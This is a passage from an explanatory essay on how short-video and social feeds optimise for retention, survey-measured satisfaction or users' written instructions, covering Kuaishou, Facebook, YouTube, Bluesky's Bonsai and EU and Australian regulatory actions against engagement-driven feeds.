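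At first, the method had no mathematical guarantee. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) supplied algorithms whose average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks towards zero over time. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about how feedback relates to reward, and the problem can't be solved without those assumptions.

This approach handles ambiguous signals better than it handles temptation. If Mara reliably watches fights to the end and never presses dislike, the method will infer that they satisfy her. It also assumes that watching to the end means the same thing for a fight as for a recipe, which is false when temptation keeps her watching the fight.

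### Return time as a target at Kuaishou

These methods try to separate satisfaction from other causes of behaviour, but Kuaishou has made return visits themselves the target. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, which trains a recommender to minimise the time between the end of each session and the start of the next, with later gaps counting for slightly less.

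RLUR chooses videos indirectly, by weighting the predictions that Kuaishou's existing models make about eight reactions, including watch time, likes and comments. Each time the app requests more videos, RLUR sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the user gets the six videos with the highest weighted sums. RLUR's weights can change from one request to the next, unlike X's.

Return times are hard to learn from because they arrive hours or days late, depend on outside events, and are always short for people who use the app a lot. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by its predicted value and train separate policies for very active and less active users. They also add quicker rewards for watch time and interactions, plus a curiosity bonus. Their method, RLUR, still optimizes for engagement within the session, so its results do not come from return times alone.

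In a live test against a standard method of tuning the weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days. The number of daily users rose by 0.2%, and the share of users returning the next day rose by 0.053%. These changes are small but well beyond chance on a platform of this size, and Kuaishou adopted the method.

Cai and colleagues state that retention reflects satisfaction, but they did not test this. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, higher retention can come with lower satisfaction. Suppose each session on a feed of fights directly triggers 0.45 further visits through impulse and 0.1 through satisfaction, while each session on a science feed triggers 0.1 and 0.4. With a base rate of 0.3 visits a day, Mara would return every 1.5 days on average for the fights and every 1.7 days for the science. A platform that minimises return time would choose the fights, while one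 that ranks by estimated utility would choose the science. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions so moreish that impulse keeps bringing people back.

*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a related project by researchers at Kuaishou and Nanyang Technological University, uses the phrase "human preferences" in a potentially misleading way. A teacher compares two histories of app use and picks the better one, and the recommender learns a reward from these judgements. In the experiments, the teacher was a short program that ranked longer sessions and quicker returns higher, so the preferences were the platform's and users had no say in them.

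### Breaks that increase use

A platform that cares about return visits may also have a commercial reason to interrupt people. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, assume that using a feed wears out a person's interest, which recovers with rest. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with use as the predator and interest as the prey:

change in use = use × (b × interest × (1 − p) − a)

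change in interest = interest × (c × (1 − interest) − d × use × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of recommendations the platform replaces with a suggestion to take a break, and interest runs from 0 to 1. Good recommendations increase use at rate b when interest is full, and use otherwise fades at rate a. Interest recovers at rate c, and use depletes it at rate d. Without breaks, use climbs until interest runs low, then falls until interest recovers. These swings get smaller over time.

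Setting both changes to zero gives the long-run level of use, which is highest when the share of breaks is p = 1 − 2a/b. The people whom the recommendations excite most therefore need the most breaks. If a/b is 0.25, half the recommendations should be breaks, and long-run use rises by a third. If a/b is 0.4, one in five should be a break, and use rises by about 4%. If a/b is 0.5 or more, breaks only reduce use.

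Saig and Rosenfeld estimate each user's ideal break rate by trying a few rates on small groups. In simulations based on real film ratings, this raised use by about 6% compared with never suggesting a break. Suggesting a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold worked nearly as well if the threshold was optimal, but setting it slightly lower did harm.

Saig and Rosenfeld suggest that long-term engagement and wellbeing are closely linked, but their model includes no measure of wellbeing. It recommends a break only when it will lead to more use later. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break can help the user because she watches less, and a platform following Saig and Rosenfeld's formula would never offer such a break.

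### Returning out of habit

People also return because a notification arrives, because their friends are on the app, or because they always open it at ten o'clock. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that users may keep returning to an app that fails to serve their long-term goals, and they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model. They argue that return visits should at least be a better guide to utility than engagement is, because other research has found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention.

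That is plausible on average, but habit is a serious problem for this method. It only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the slow one may not be satisfaction. Allcott and colleagues found that habit can take weeks to fade, and when it does, the model will count it as utility.

The error depends on what forms the habit. If Mara would open the app at ten whatever she had watched the night before, her habit mostly raises μ, the base rate, and barely changes the ranking. Pressure from friends has much the same effect. But if gossip builds a stronger habit than science does, perhaps because she watches more of it at a time, it will raise her visit rate for weeks, and the model will infer that she values it.

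Return visits can also understate satisfaction. Someone who finds a good video on fixing a tap has no reason to look for another the next day, while someone who finds a bad one might.

### Data that could tell habit from satisfaction

Platforms already have some of the evidence they would need. They know which visits follow a notification, and could stop sending notifications to a random group of users to see which visits disappear. They can also estimate why someone opened the app. Zang, Song and colleagues (2024), at Kuaishou and Renmin University, worked on predicting whether a user opens an app to search or to browse. A visit to look something up is probably deliberate, although many people browse on purpose too.

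A platform could test for habit more directly by showing one random group more gossip for a month and another group more science, then giving both groups the same feed. People who had been returning for the content should adjust once they notice it is gone. If the gossip group kept visiting more often than the science group for weeks afterwards, habit would be the more likely explanation.

A ten-second wait before the feed opens should hardly matter to someone with a reason to visit, but it would put off some people who open the app by reflex. If the wait prevented more return visits after evenings spent on gossip than after evenings spent on science, that would suggest gossip brings people back with less thought. The remaining visits would not all be satisfying, since a strong compulsion could outlast ten seconds.

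Platforms could also look at how people restrain themselves, such as by setting limits, switching off notifications or deleting the app. Suppose a model of return visits gives gossip a high utility score, but the sessions in which people exceed their own limits are full of gossip. That would be a good reason to doubt the score, and visit times alone would not have revealed this pattern.

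## Surveys as evidence of satisfaction

When users set limits on an app or delete it, they reveal something about how they feel about their time on it as a whole, but little about any one clip. A platform can ask a user directly whether she was glad to have watched a clip of a bar fight. It can ask about only a tiny share of what people watch, so it trains a model on the answers and uses it to predict the rest.

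### From a few answers to a score for every clip

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works on Facebook's short videos:

1. Pick viewing sessions at random each day and ask one question in the feed, about how well the video matches the user's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply.
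3. Turn each answer into a yes or a no, and train a small model to predict it. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes.
4. Run the small model on the candidate videos and feed its output into the ranking score. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest drop.

Facebook previously used hand-written rules to infer interest from behaviour. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised that to 63.2%, but it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks.

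YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. In 2021 it explained that it counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time", and that it held back some answers from training to check its model's predictions. If Mara watches the fight for eighty seconds and gives it two stars, then watches the joke for four seconds and gives it five, her valued watch time is four seconds. The joke ranks first, but because the measure still counts seconds, a ten-minute video that she watched in full and gave four stars would count 150 times as much.

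YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone to decide what to recommend. It notes that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend those videos. Its current public explanation, *Recommendations*, mentions satisfaction surveys but not valued watch time. A help page for creators lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of YouTube's two goals and survey responses as one of many signals. YouTube doesn't disclose on either page how much weight it gives the responses.

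Facebook began asking users whether links were "worth your time" in May 2019 and extended the question to photos and videos that August, according to its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) argues that the answers add information beyond likes and comments because people mostly give them outside the immediate reaction to a post. Meta still uses the answers to predict what else people will find worthwhile, and combines that prediction with others in the main Feed's relevance score. The question differs from the one on Reels, which asks about interests. Mara might say that the war report was worth her time but didn't match her interests, and the reverse about the celebrity gossip.

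Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou puts a questionnaire under about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of these. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At this rate, a user who watches 360 clips every evening would answer less than once a month.

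So few questionnaire answers would normally have little effect on a model that also learns from behavioural data. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of the network on the questionnaires alone and block the behavioural data from changing it. They then train the main ranking model on pairs of videos, one satisfying and one not, to score the satisfying one higher.

Users engaged more than usual with the videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others, which shows that they weren't answering the survey at random. But a survey that always matched behaviour would add nothing to the behavioural data. The most important cases are those where the two differ, as when someone watches a video of a fight twice and dislikes it.

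### Retention and the choice of question

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms already predicted how users would answer survey questions about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If the predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation picks the item a user would rate higher in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

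The review found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement retains users better than a chronological feed. It also found that adding other signals can improve retention further, and that short tests can miss this. A two-week experiment would have favoured clickbait in two cases, one at Facebook and one at YouTube. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube's watch time fell by 0.5% in the three weeks after it demoted tabloid-style videos, then recovered and rose within three months.

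There was less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Companies have since published some field tests.

| Question behind the model | Retention | Other behaviour | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? (Facebook Reels) | Better, no figure given | Total engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
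| Are you likely to return for more like this? (Meta) | Sessions per user +0.03% | Skips −0.19%, "not interested" −2.6% | None reported |
| Are you satisfied with this video? (Kuaishou, two settings) | Seven-day measure +0.04% | Watch time +0.46% and +0.56% | Satisfied +0.5% and +0.9%, dissatisfied −1.1% and −0.7% |

The retention gains are tiny, and the margin of error on the sessions figure (±0.026) is nearly as large as the figure itself. The improvement in survey answers is more interesting because it means the predictions carried over to real users. This evidence would be more convincing if the companies had trained on one question and tested with another, for instance by asking people the next day whether they were glad to have seen the video.

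Li and colleagues take the rise in watch time as a sign of lasting value to users. The questionnaire answers are better evidence, because the test ran for seven days and, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can watch more while being less satisfied. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), proposes a method meant to correct bias in satisfaction labels. The method improved on Li and colleagues' system in another seven-day test, but the "user satisfaction metrics" in that test were retention, time spent, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, all of which measure behaviour.

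The second row of the table comes from Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked three survey questions in 18 countries, collecting a separate sample of about 59,000 to 76,000 responses for each, and tested which answers helped predict whether a person would return the next day. Their model was right 78.0% of the time without any survey answers and 83.0% of the time with the answer about returning. Adding the "worth your time" answer instead left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding the answer about interest match raised it to 78.2%.

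That is a striking result for a single answer about a single video. It also shows how a company could use surveys and still mostly measure retention, because choosing questions by how well they predict retention tends to favor questions about retention. The winning question asks people to forecast their own use. Someone who opens the app every night out of habit can truthfully say she is likely to return for more gossip, whether or not she is pleased about it.

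Bakhshi and colleagues report that answers about returning correlated at .63 with answers about whether content was "worth your time", but their confidence interval, .71 to .75, doesn't contain that number, so at least one of the figures is wrong. They used the predictions cautiously in the live test, giving a video a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76, a penalty that grew as the chance fell below 0.38, and no change in between. Users reported less content and gave less negative feedback, which suggests that the feed improved in ways that people noticed.

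### Does satisfaction rise or fall with session length?

Kleinberg and colleagues propose a way to use surveys that requires far fewer answers than ranking does. The platform asks people how satisfied they were with a whole session, then checks whether reported satisfaction rises or falls with session length. Their Theorem 5.1 gives the pattern each kind of feed should produce.

In the model, only clips that the reflective system wanted have any value (v each on average), but every clip reduces utility by W. The expected utility of a session of t clips is therefore v times the expected number of wanted clips, minus Wt.

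The case p = q is the easiest to work out. Moreishness and span are equal, so if we know only that the session lasted t clips, every split is equally likely, from one wanted clip to t wanted clips. The average number of wanted clips is (t + 1)/2, which gives

expected utility at length t = v(t + 1)/2 − Wt

Each additional clip changes utility by v/2 − W. Let W = 1. If v is 1.5, utility falls by 0.25 per additional clip, from 0.5 for a one-clip session to −1.75 for ten clips. If v is 3, it rises by 0.5 per additional clip, from 2 to 6.5. Additional clips raise utility only if v is greater than 2W, because on average the user wants only half of the extra time, and the value of that half has to offset W for every additional clip.

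A falling line means that the long visits are the bad ones. People can still be better off with the app. With v = 1.5 and p = q = 0.4, for example, the average visit is worth about 0.17, because most visits are short.

When span is greater than moreishness (q > p), long sessions mostly reflect real interest. Utility then rises with session length throughout if v is above 2W, and otherwise rises once sessions pass a certain length. When moreishness is greater, utility falls with session length throughout if v is below 2W, and otherwise rises up to a certain length and then falls.

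Surveys can distinguish between feeds that a log cannot. For example, the earlier pair of feeds with p and q swapped produce the same distribution of session lengths, but with v = 3, Mara's expected utility at each length is quite different on the two feeds.

| Clips in the session | Utility if q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | Utility if q = 0.8, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
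| 30 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

On the second feed, satisfaction peaks at nine clips and turns negative after 21. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform seeing this rise and fall should conclude that its content is valuable but very moreish, and consider helping users limit their sessions.

The test assumes that sessions differ in length only by chance, but real sessions also differ for other reasons. On a free Sunday Mara may stay longer and mind less because she has nothing else to do, so the long sessions will look more satisfying for a reason unrelated to the clips. People who like the app more may also use it for longer. A platform could reduce both problems by comparing the same person's sessions at the same time of week.

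Another option is to ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the model, the average gap between the number of clips people wanted to watch and the number they watched indicates how moreish the feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this gap the target, since it is zero for anyone who never opens the app. The feed with the smallest gap also may not be the best one if moreish clips are more enjoyable.

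### Value as a hidden variable

Users also volunteer feedback outside surveys by pressing buttons such as "See less often". Few people press them, but a press is much clearer evidence of what a user values than a view is. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses such a button to infer what all the other behaviours indicate about what users value.

"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and viewing time are noisy signs of V. To learn how much each sign reveals, the designer has to pick one action, called the anchor, and assume what it means. For Twitter, the paper uses "See less often" as the anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on an item they value.

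An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose that users value half of all items and press the button on 2%, but never on one they value. They then press it on 4% of unvalued items. If they press it on only 0.4% of the items they reply to, about a tenth of those items must be unvalued (0.4/4). A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user values the item, even though nobody has observed V.

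The calculation assumes that replying and pressing the button are related only through value. This is badly wrong for clicks, because people often open an item to find out what it is before rejecting it. If they press the button on 5% of the items they click on, the same calculation gives a 125% chance that such an item has no value. Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem with their simplest model, which produced negative probabilities of value for almost every behaviour. They therefore let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had already clicked on or opened the item.

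The full method assumes that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the user has done, that it doesn't cause any of the other behaviours, and that a press means the same thing with or without an earlier click. The designer also has to supply a starting estimate of how often users value what they get.

They fitted the model to three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications, covering millions of users. A click implied a 65% chance that the user valued the notification, watching a video 77%, a reply 93% and looking at a tweet for more than twelve seconds 95%. The estimates also depended on which behaviours occurred together. Spending a long time in the app implied a 91% chance if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if she had clicked on it inside the app, where she was already spending time. A weighted sum like the one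 that ranks most feeds would count the time equally in both cases.

These percentages depend on assumptions that the researchers couldn't test with their data. They assumed that users valued half of the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm and none of those sent at random. They admit that this step needs care, because an algorithm built to get clicks may produce more clicks without producing more value. The order of the behaviours is more informative than the exact numbers, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because the researchers had revised the model until the order looked sensible. They suggest comparing the model's output with survey answers but do not report doing so.

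The high figure for replies is also hard to reconcile with Epstein and colleagues' later audit of X, in which people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Like the other models of behaviour, this one treats temptation as value if the user never presses the button. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using the "favourite" button as a positive anchor, but people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. A survey answer might be a better anchor than either button, provided the people who answer resemble those who don't.

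### Who answers

Suppose a platform asks 100,000 viewers of a bar fight clip whether they were satisfied with it, and 40,000 were. Satisfied viewers answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1% of the time, perhaps because people who feel queasy swipe on quickly. The platform receives 1,200 positive answers and 600 negative ones, and concludes that 67% of viewers were satisfied when only 40% were. The response rate is 1.8%, about what Kuaishou gets. Asking ten times as many people would only make the platform more confident in the same wrong estimate. If half the viewers of a cookery clip were satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers answered at the same rate, its survey score would be 50%. The platform would then rank the fight above the cookery clip, even though a smaller share of the fight's viewers were satisfied.

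Companies correct for differences in response rates by weighting, which works when the differences follow something they can observe. Suppose a company surveys 100,000 viewers. Half are heavy users, of whom 60% were satisfied, and half are light users, of whom 20% were. If 3% of heavy users and 1% of light users respond, the raw result is 1,000 positive answers out of 2,000, or 50%. Counting each light user's answer three times gives the true figure of 40%.

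Bakhshi and colleagues weight their survey answers in this way, by age, region, time on the platform and activity level. But such weighting would not fix the problem in the first example if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers were alike on all four measures. To correct for it, the platform would have to know who was dissatisfied, which is what it was trying to find out.

The rule for when to show the question can also leave people out. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that the answer is based on real viewing. A viewer who dislikes a forty-second clip and swipes away after three seconds never gets the question. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about skipped videos as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that ask about a whole session when the user next opens the app, which misses everyone who was unhappy enough not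 to come back.

### Wording and mood

Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that users answer very differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, because most things meet a standard as low as "worth your time". YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

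A company can also word a survey to get the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that it can try different questions until an innocuous one justifies a controversial change in ranking. Former Facebook employees have said that the company adopted the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but the company was then using the survey to support its own judgement as well as to record users' judgements.

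Mood also affects survey answers. In Tam and Inzlicht's last experiment, people were more bored in whichever half of the session came second. If the same happens on a feed, a clip will get worse ratings later in a session, and a model that doesn't account for timing will attribute the lower ratings to the clip itself. Averaging over many users helps only if they see the clip at different points in their sessions.

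### A good clip and a good life

Li and colleagues designed their questionnaire to capture the immediate experience of one video. It may do that well and still miss what bothers Mara about her evening. She could tap "Satisfied" under every clip and regret watching for an hour and a quarter longer than she intended. Her anxiety after the war report would appear days later, so a question asked at the time would not record it. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the articles that people enjoyed more left them feeling less well off, so the answer also depends on whether the platform asks about enjoyment or about feeling well off.

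Some platforms ask people about their overall experience or attitudes. The answers are closer to what users value, but changes in ranking hardly affect them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the effect on broad measures such as wellbeing is typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found that general wellbeing was no different in a group that had kept the old version for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

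Small effects should be expected, since five extra weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. A company would need about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual significance threshold. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. A 1% average change, for example, might be a 10% change for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Someone with an eating disorder may react to a run of diet videos differently from most people.

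Workshop participants had more success with narrow questions. For example, they could reduce the share of teenagers who reported unwanted contact from strangers even when general wellbeing stayed the same. One platform recommended asking about sessions as a compromise, since an evening is long enough for users to stay on longer than they intended and short enough for a change in the feed to affect their answers.

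## Feeds that follow users' explicit instructions

A survey answer affects a feed only indirectly, through a model that generalises from a few people's answers to the clips everyone sees. Mara might prefer to tell the platform to stop showing her bar fights and have it obey. Platforms have long offered buttons for this, and some now offer lists of topics. With language models, users can also describe the whole feed they want in a sentence or two.

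### Buttons and topic lists

The simplest instruction is a tap on "not interested". A feed that ranks clips by a weighted sum treats the tap as one more behaviour to predict and weigh against the others, not as a command. In the earlier example with invented weights, the fight scored 0.27, which included a penalty for a 1% chance that Mara would tap "not interested". Suppose she taps it and the predicted chance rises to 3%. The fight's score falls to 0.07, and she sees fewer fights. But if she then watches the few that still get through, the prediction may drift back to 1% and the fights will return, whereas a rule against fights would keep them out whatever she watched.

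Something like this might explain why people complain that the effects of such buttons don't last. The European Commission, the EU's executive, found that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, as Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026).

Many people have tried to steer their feeds. In Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a British report, 50% of respondents said they had acted to change their algorithm after seeing harmful or unwanted content. This is consistent with the low rates at which people press feed-control buttons, since someone who pressed one once, a year ago, could truthfully say yes.

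Instagram's Your Algorithm lets users give instructions about topics instead of single posts. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram first lists topics based on the user's activity. The user then marks what she does and doesn't like, and the system adjusts its ranking. Instagram began testing the tool on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and announced it for the main feed in June.

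The list lets users see what the platform has inferred about them. Mara might be surprised to find street fights on hers, and could remove them. But a list that starts from her behaviour may leave out subjects her feed has never shown her. Topics are also too coarse to capture some preferences. She may want war reporting without graphic footage, or a comedian's jokes without the same comedian's gossip.

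### From a sentence to a feed

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that accepts instructions in ordinary language. They developed it at Princeton for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Bonsai works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The user describes the feed she wants. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and into lists of what to include and what to limit. She can edit all of these.
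2. **Sourcing.** The system collects posts from the past 96 hours, up to 100 from each source, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. **Curating.** The language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions. Posts of a kind she strongly prefers get 8 to 10, those she didn't mention get 3 or 4, and those she never wants to see get 0, which removes them.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. She chooses the balance from four presets, including "Focused" and "Trending".

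The last stage uses a weighted Borda count, a voting method that gives each post points for its position on each of the three lists. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the reposts and twice the replies. Suppose Mara asks for war reporting and science jokes, and three posts remain. First place on a list earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The weights in this example are invented.

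| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total if relevance counts 60% and the others 20% each | Total if popularity counts 60% and the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War report | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Science joke | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Film trailer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Only positions matter, so a trailer with a million likes does no better than one that narrowly beats the war report. Other people's engagement still counts, but Mara decides how much. Her own watching and liking aren't used in the calculation, which breaks the feedback loop between her fast reactions and her feed.

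### Fifteen users and 36 feeds

El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai in July and August 2025 with 15 Bluesky users, who had access to it for a median of 11 days. They interviewed each participant before and after. The participants built 36 feeds. Twenty covered several subjects, and the rest focused on one, such as college basketball or video game development. Fifteen feeds included instructions to exclude something.

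Seven annotators each compared 60 posts with the user's written instructions to check whether the feeds followed them. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better and 16% as not relevant. Another 7% were posts that the user had explicitly asked to exclude. These ratings measure how well the feeds followed instructions, which is what the system is meant to do. They don't show whether users were more satisfied than they would have been with another feed, and the study had no control group to test this.

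The interviews reveal more about what users gained. One participant was glad to like and reply to posts without worrying about how that would affect the feed. Another had noticed that lingering on a post could fill a feed with similar ones "even though maybe you weren't even that interested in it". Several valued being able to filter a person's posts by subject. One wanted to see research posts from people he followed but not their political posts, and muting 30 keywords on Bluesky had not achieved this.

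Instructing the feed took effort. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with the first version and hardly changed it. For the other six, the first feed fell short, and they either gave up on it or built a different one. One participant liked the results but still complained, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". He suggested a hybrid in which the user sets the direction and the system learns the details from behaviour. That would save work, but the user's impulses would again influence the feed, so the designer would have to decide what happens when behaviour and instructions conflict.

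All but one of the participants were academics, and five already used custom feeds. Six of the fifteen still had trouble, and the share would probably be higher among ordinary TikTok users. Bluesky's engagement-based feeds were also weaker than those of its larger rivals, which made it easier for Bonsai to compare favorably.

Another obstacle is that running a large language model on every candidate post for every user would be slow and expensive. El Malki and colleagues don't expect a big platform to copy their design. They suggest using language models to work out users' goals and cheaper models for most of the ranking. They also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while leaving its main feed unchanged.

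### Wishes that are hard to write down

Some of the difficulty lay in putting preferences into words and had little to do with the software. One participant tried to describe his sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another kept seeing posts that recommended tools but weren't quite advertisements, and he couldn't define what he wanted to exclude. Several people wanted to point at examples instead of describing what they wanted. This brings back some of the ambiguity of a viewing log, though a user who picks out a post as an example has at least thought about it. An example has many features, and the system has to guess which one the user meant.

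People can also be less honest in written instructions than in their behaviour. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Another disliked writing rules that would create an echo chamber, but admitted that their ordinary behaviour created one anyway. Participants wrote their first instructions while thinking aloud to a researcher in an interview, so some of this reluctance may have come from having an audience.

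Users may also write instructions that they later don't want to follow. If Mara writes "only science and world news" at breakfast, she may be bored by it at eleven at night and open another app. Bonsai's users could edit their instructions at any time, including when they were tempted. A platform could make changes take effect the next day, as the limits in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment did. Mara could then still change her mind, but not on impulse. Recording when and how often people undo their own instructions would also be useful. If Mara deletes "no gossip" every night and restores it every morning, the platform can learn something from that pattern that it couldn't learn from her log or her instruction alone.

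### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case centres on whether a feed should follow users' behaviour or their instructions. The announcement describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image.

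The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't ban engagement ranking. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that Article 34 requires large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The Commission thinks TikTok did neither properly.

Its investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, according to Martin. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the harm they allege comes from repetition, not from any single clip. Officials keep the test methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests, but this also makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

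The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026).

Ignoring viewing time would help keep fights out of Mara's feed. In the earlier example, the joke scores 0.25 without it and the fight scores −0.03. It would do less to reduce the celebrity gossip, which she watched to the end and also liked. A like is deliberate, but it is still a reaction to a clip already on the screen, so a feed that treated likes as explicit preferences could keep showing Mara gossip she would rather avoid.

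The Commission's complaint is about users' wellbeing, but its remedy relies largely on what users ask for. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely request diet videos, and a feed that followed her request would lead her into the same rabbit hole. To protect users like her, TikTok would have to limit repetition regardless of what they asked for.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". TikTok may examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. The company had not yet formally responded when Dittmer wrote *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) in mid-November. Dittmer draws on research by Amnesty International and wants binding rules that make explicit preferences the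 default, so that users don't have to find them in a menu.

The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a feed that also used a few survey answers might already comply.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a separate finding from 6 February, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission believes these features put users into "autopilot mode", and it found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. In May, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) said the case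 was at the stage where TikTok could inspect the files and reply in writing.

The changes the Commission sought in the November case might spare Mara the fights, but only those it sought in the February case address the extra hour and a quarter. A feed that followed her instructions about content perfectly might keep her up even later.

### Switching the ranking off

Australia's government has proposed a blunter instruction, which would let people over 16 switch off the algorithmic feed and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Malwarebytes' *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* (2026) describes the measure, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calls "My Feed, My Way". The government released a draft Digital Duty of Care bill on 8 September 2026 and was still consulting on it when the head of Instagram criticised it two days later.

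Accounts of the measure differ on how users would reach the new feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, refers to chronological defaults, while other reports describe a choice users would have to make. The effect of automatic enrolment on American retirement savings suggests that this detail could matter more than anything else in the measure. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, a commentator argues that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control" and that the safer setting should be the default. The platform would also keep profiling people who had switched off the algorithmic feed.

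An expert quoted by the science news service Scimex objects that an all-or-nothing switch suits few people, because many may want some recommendations mixed in with posts from accounts they follow. The draft might still require finer controls.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told Australian reporters on 10 September that users who switch off its recommendations have a worse experience. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The claims about engagement and satisfaction are separate and need different evidence.

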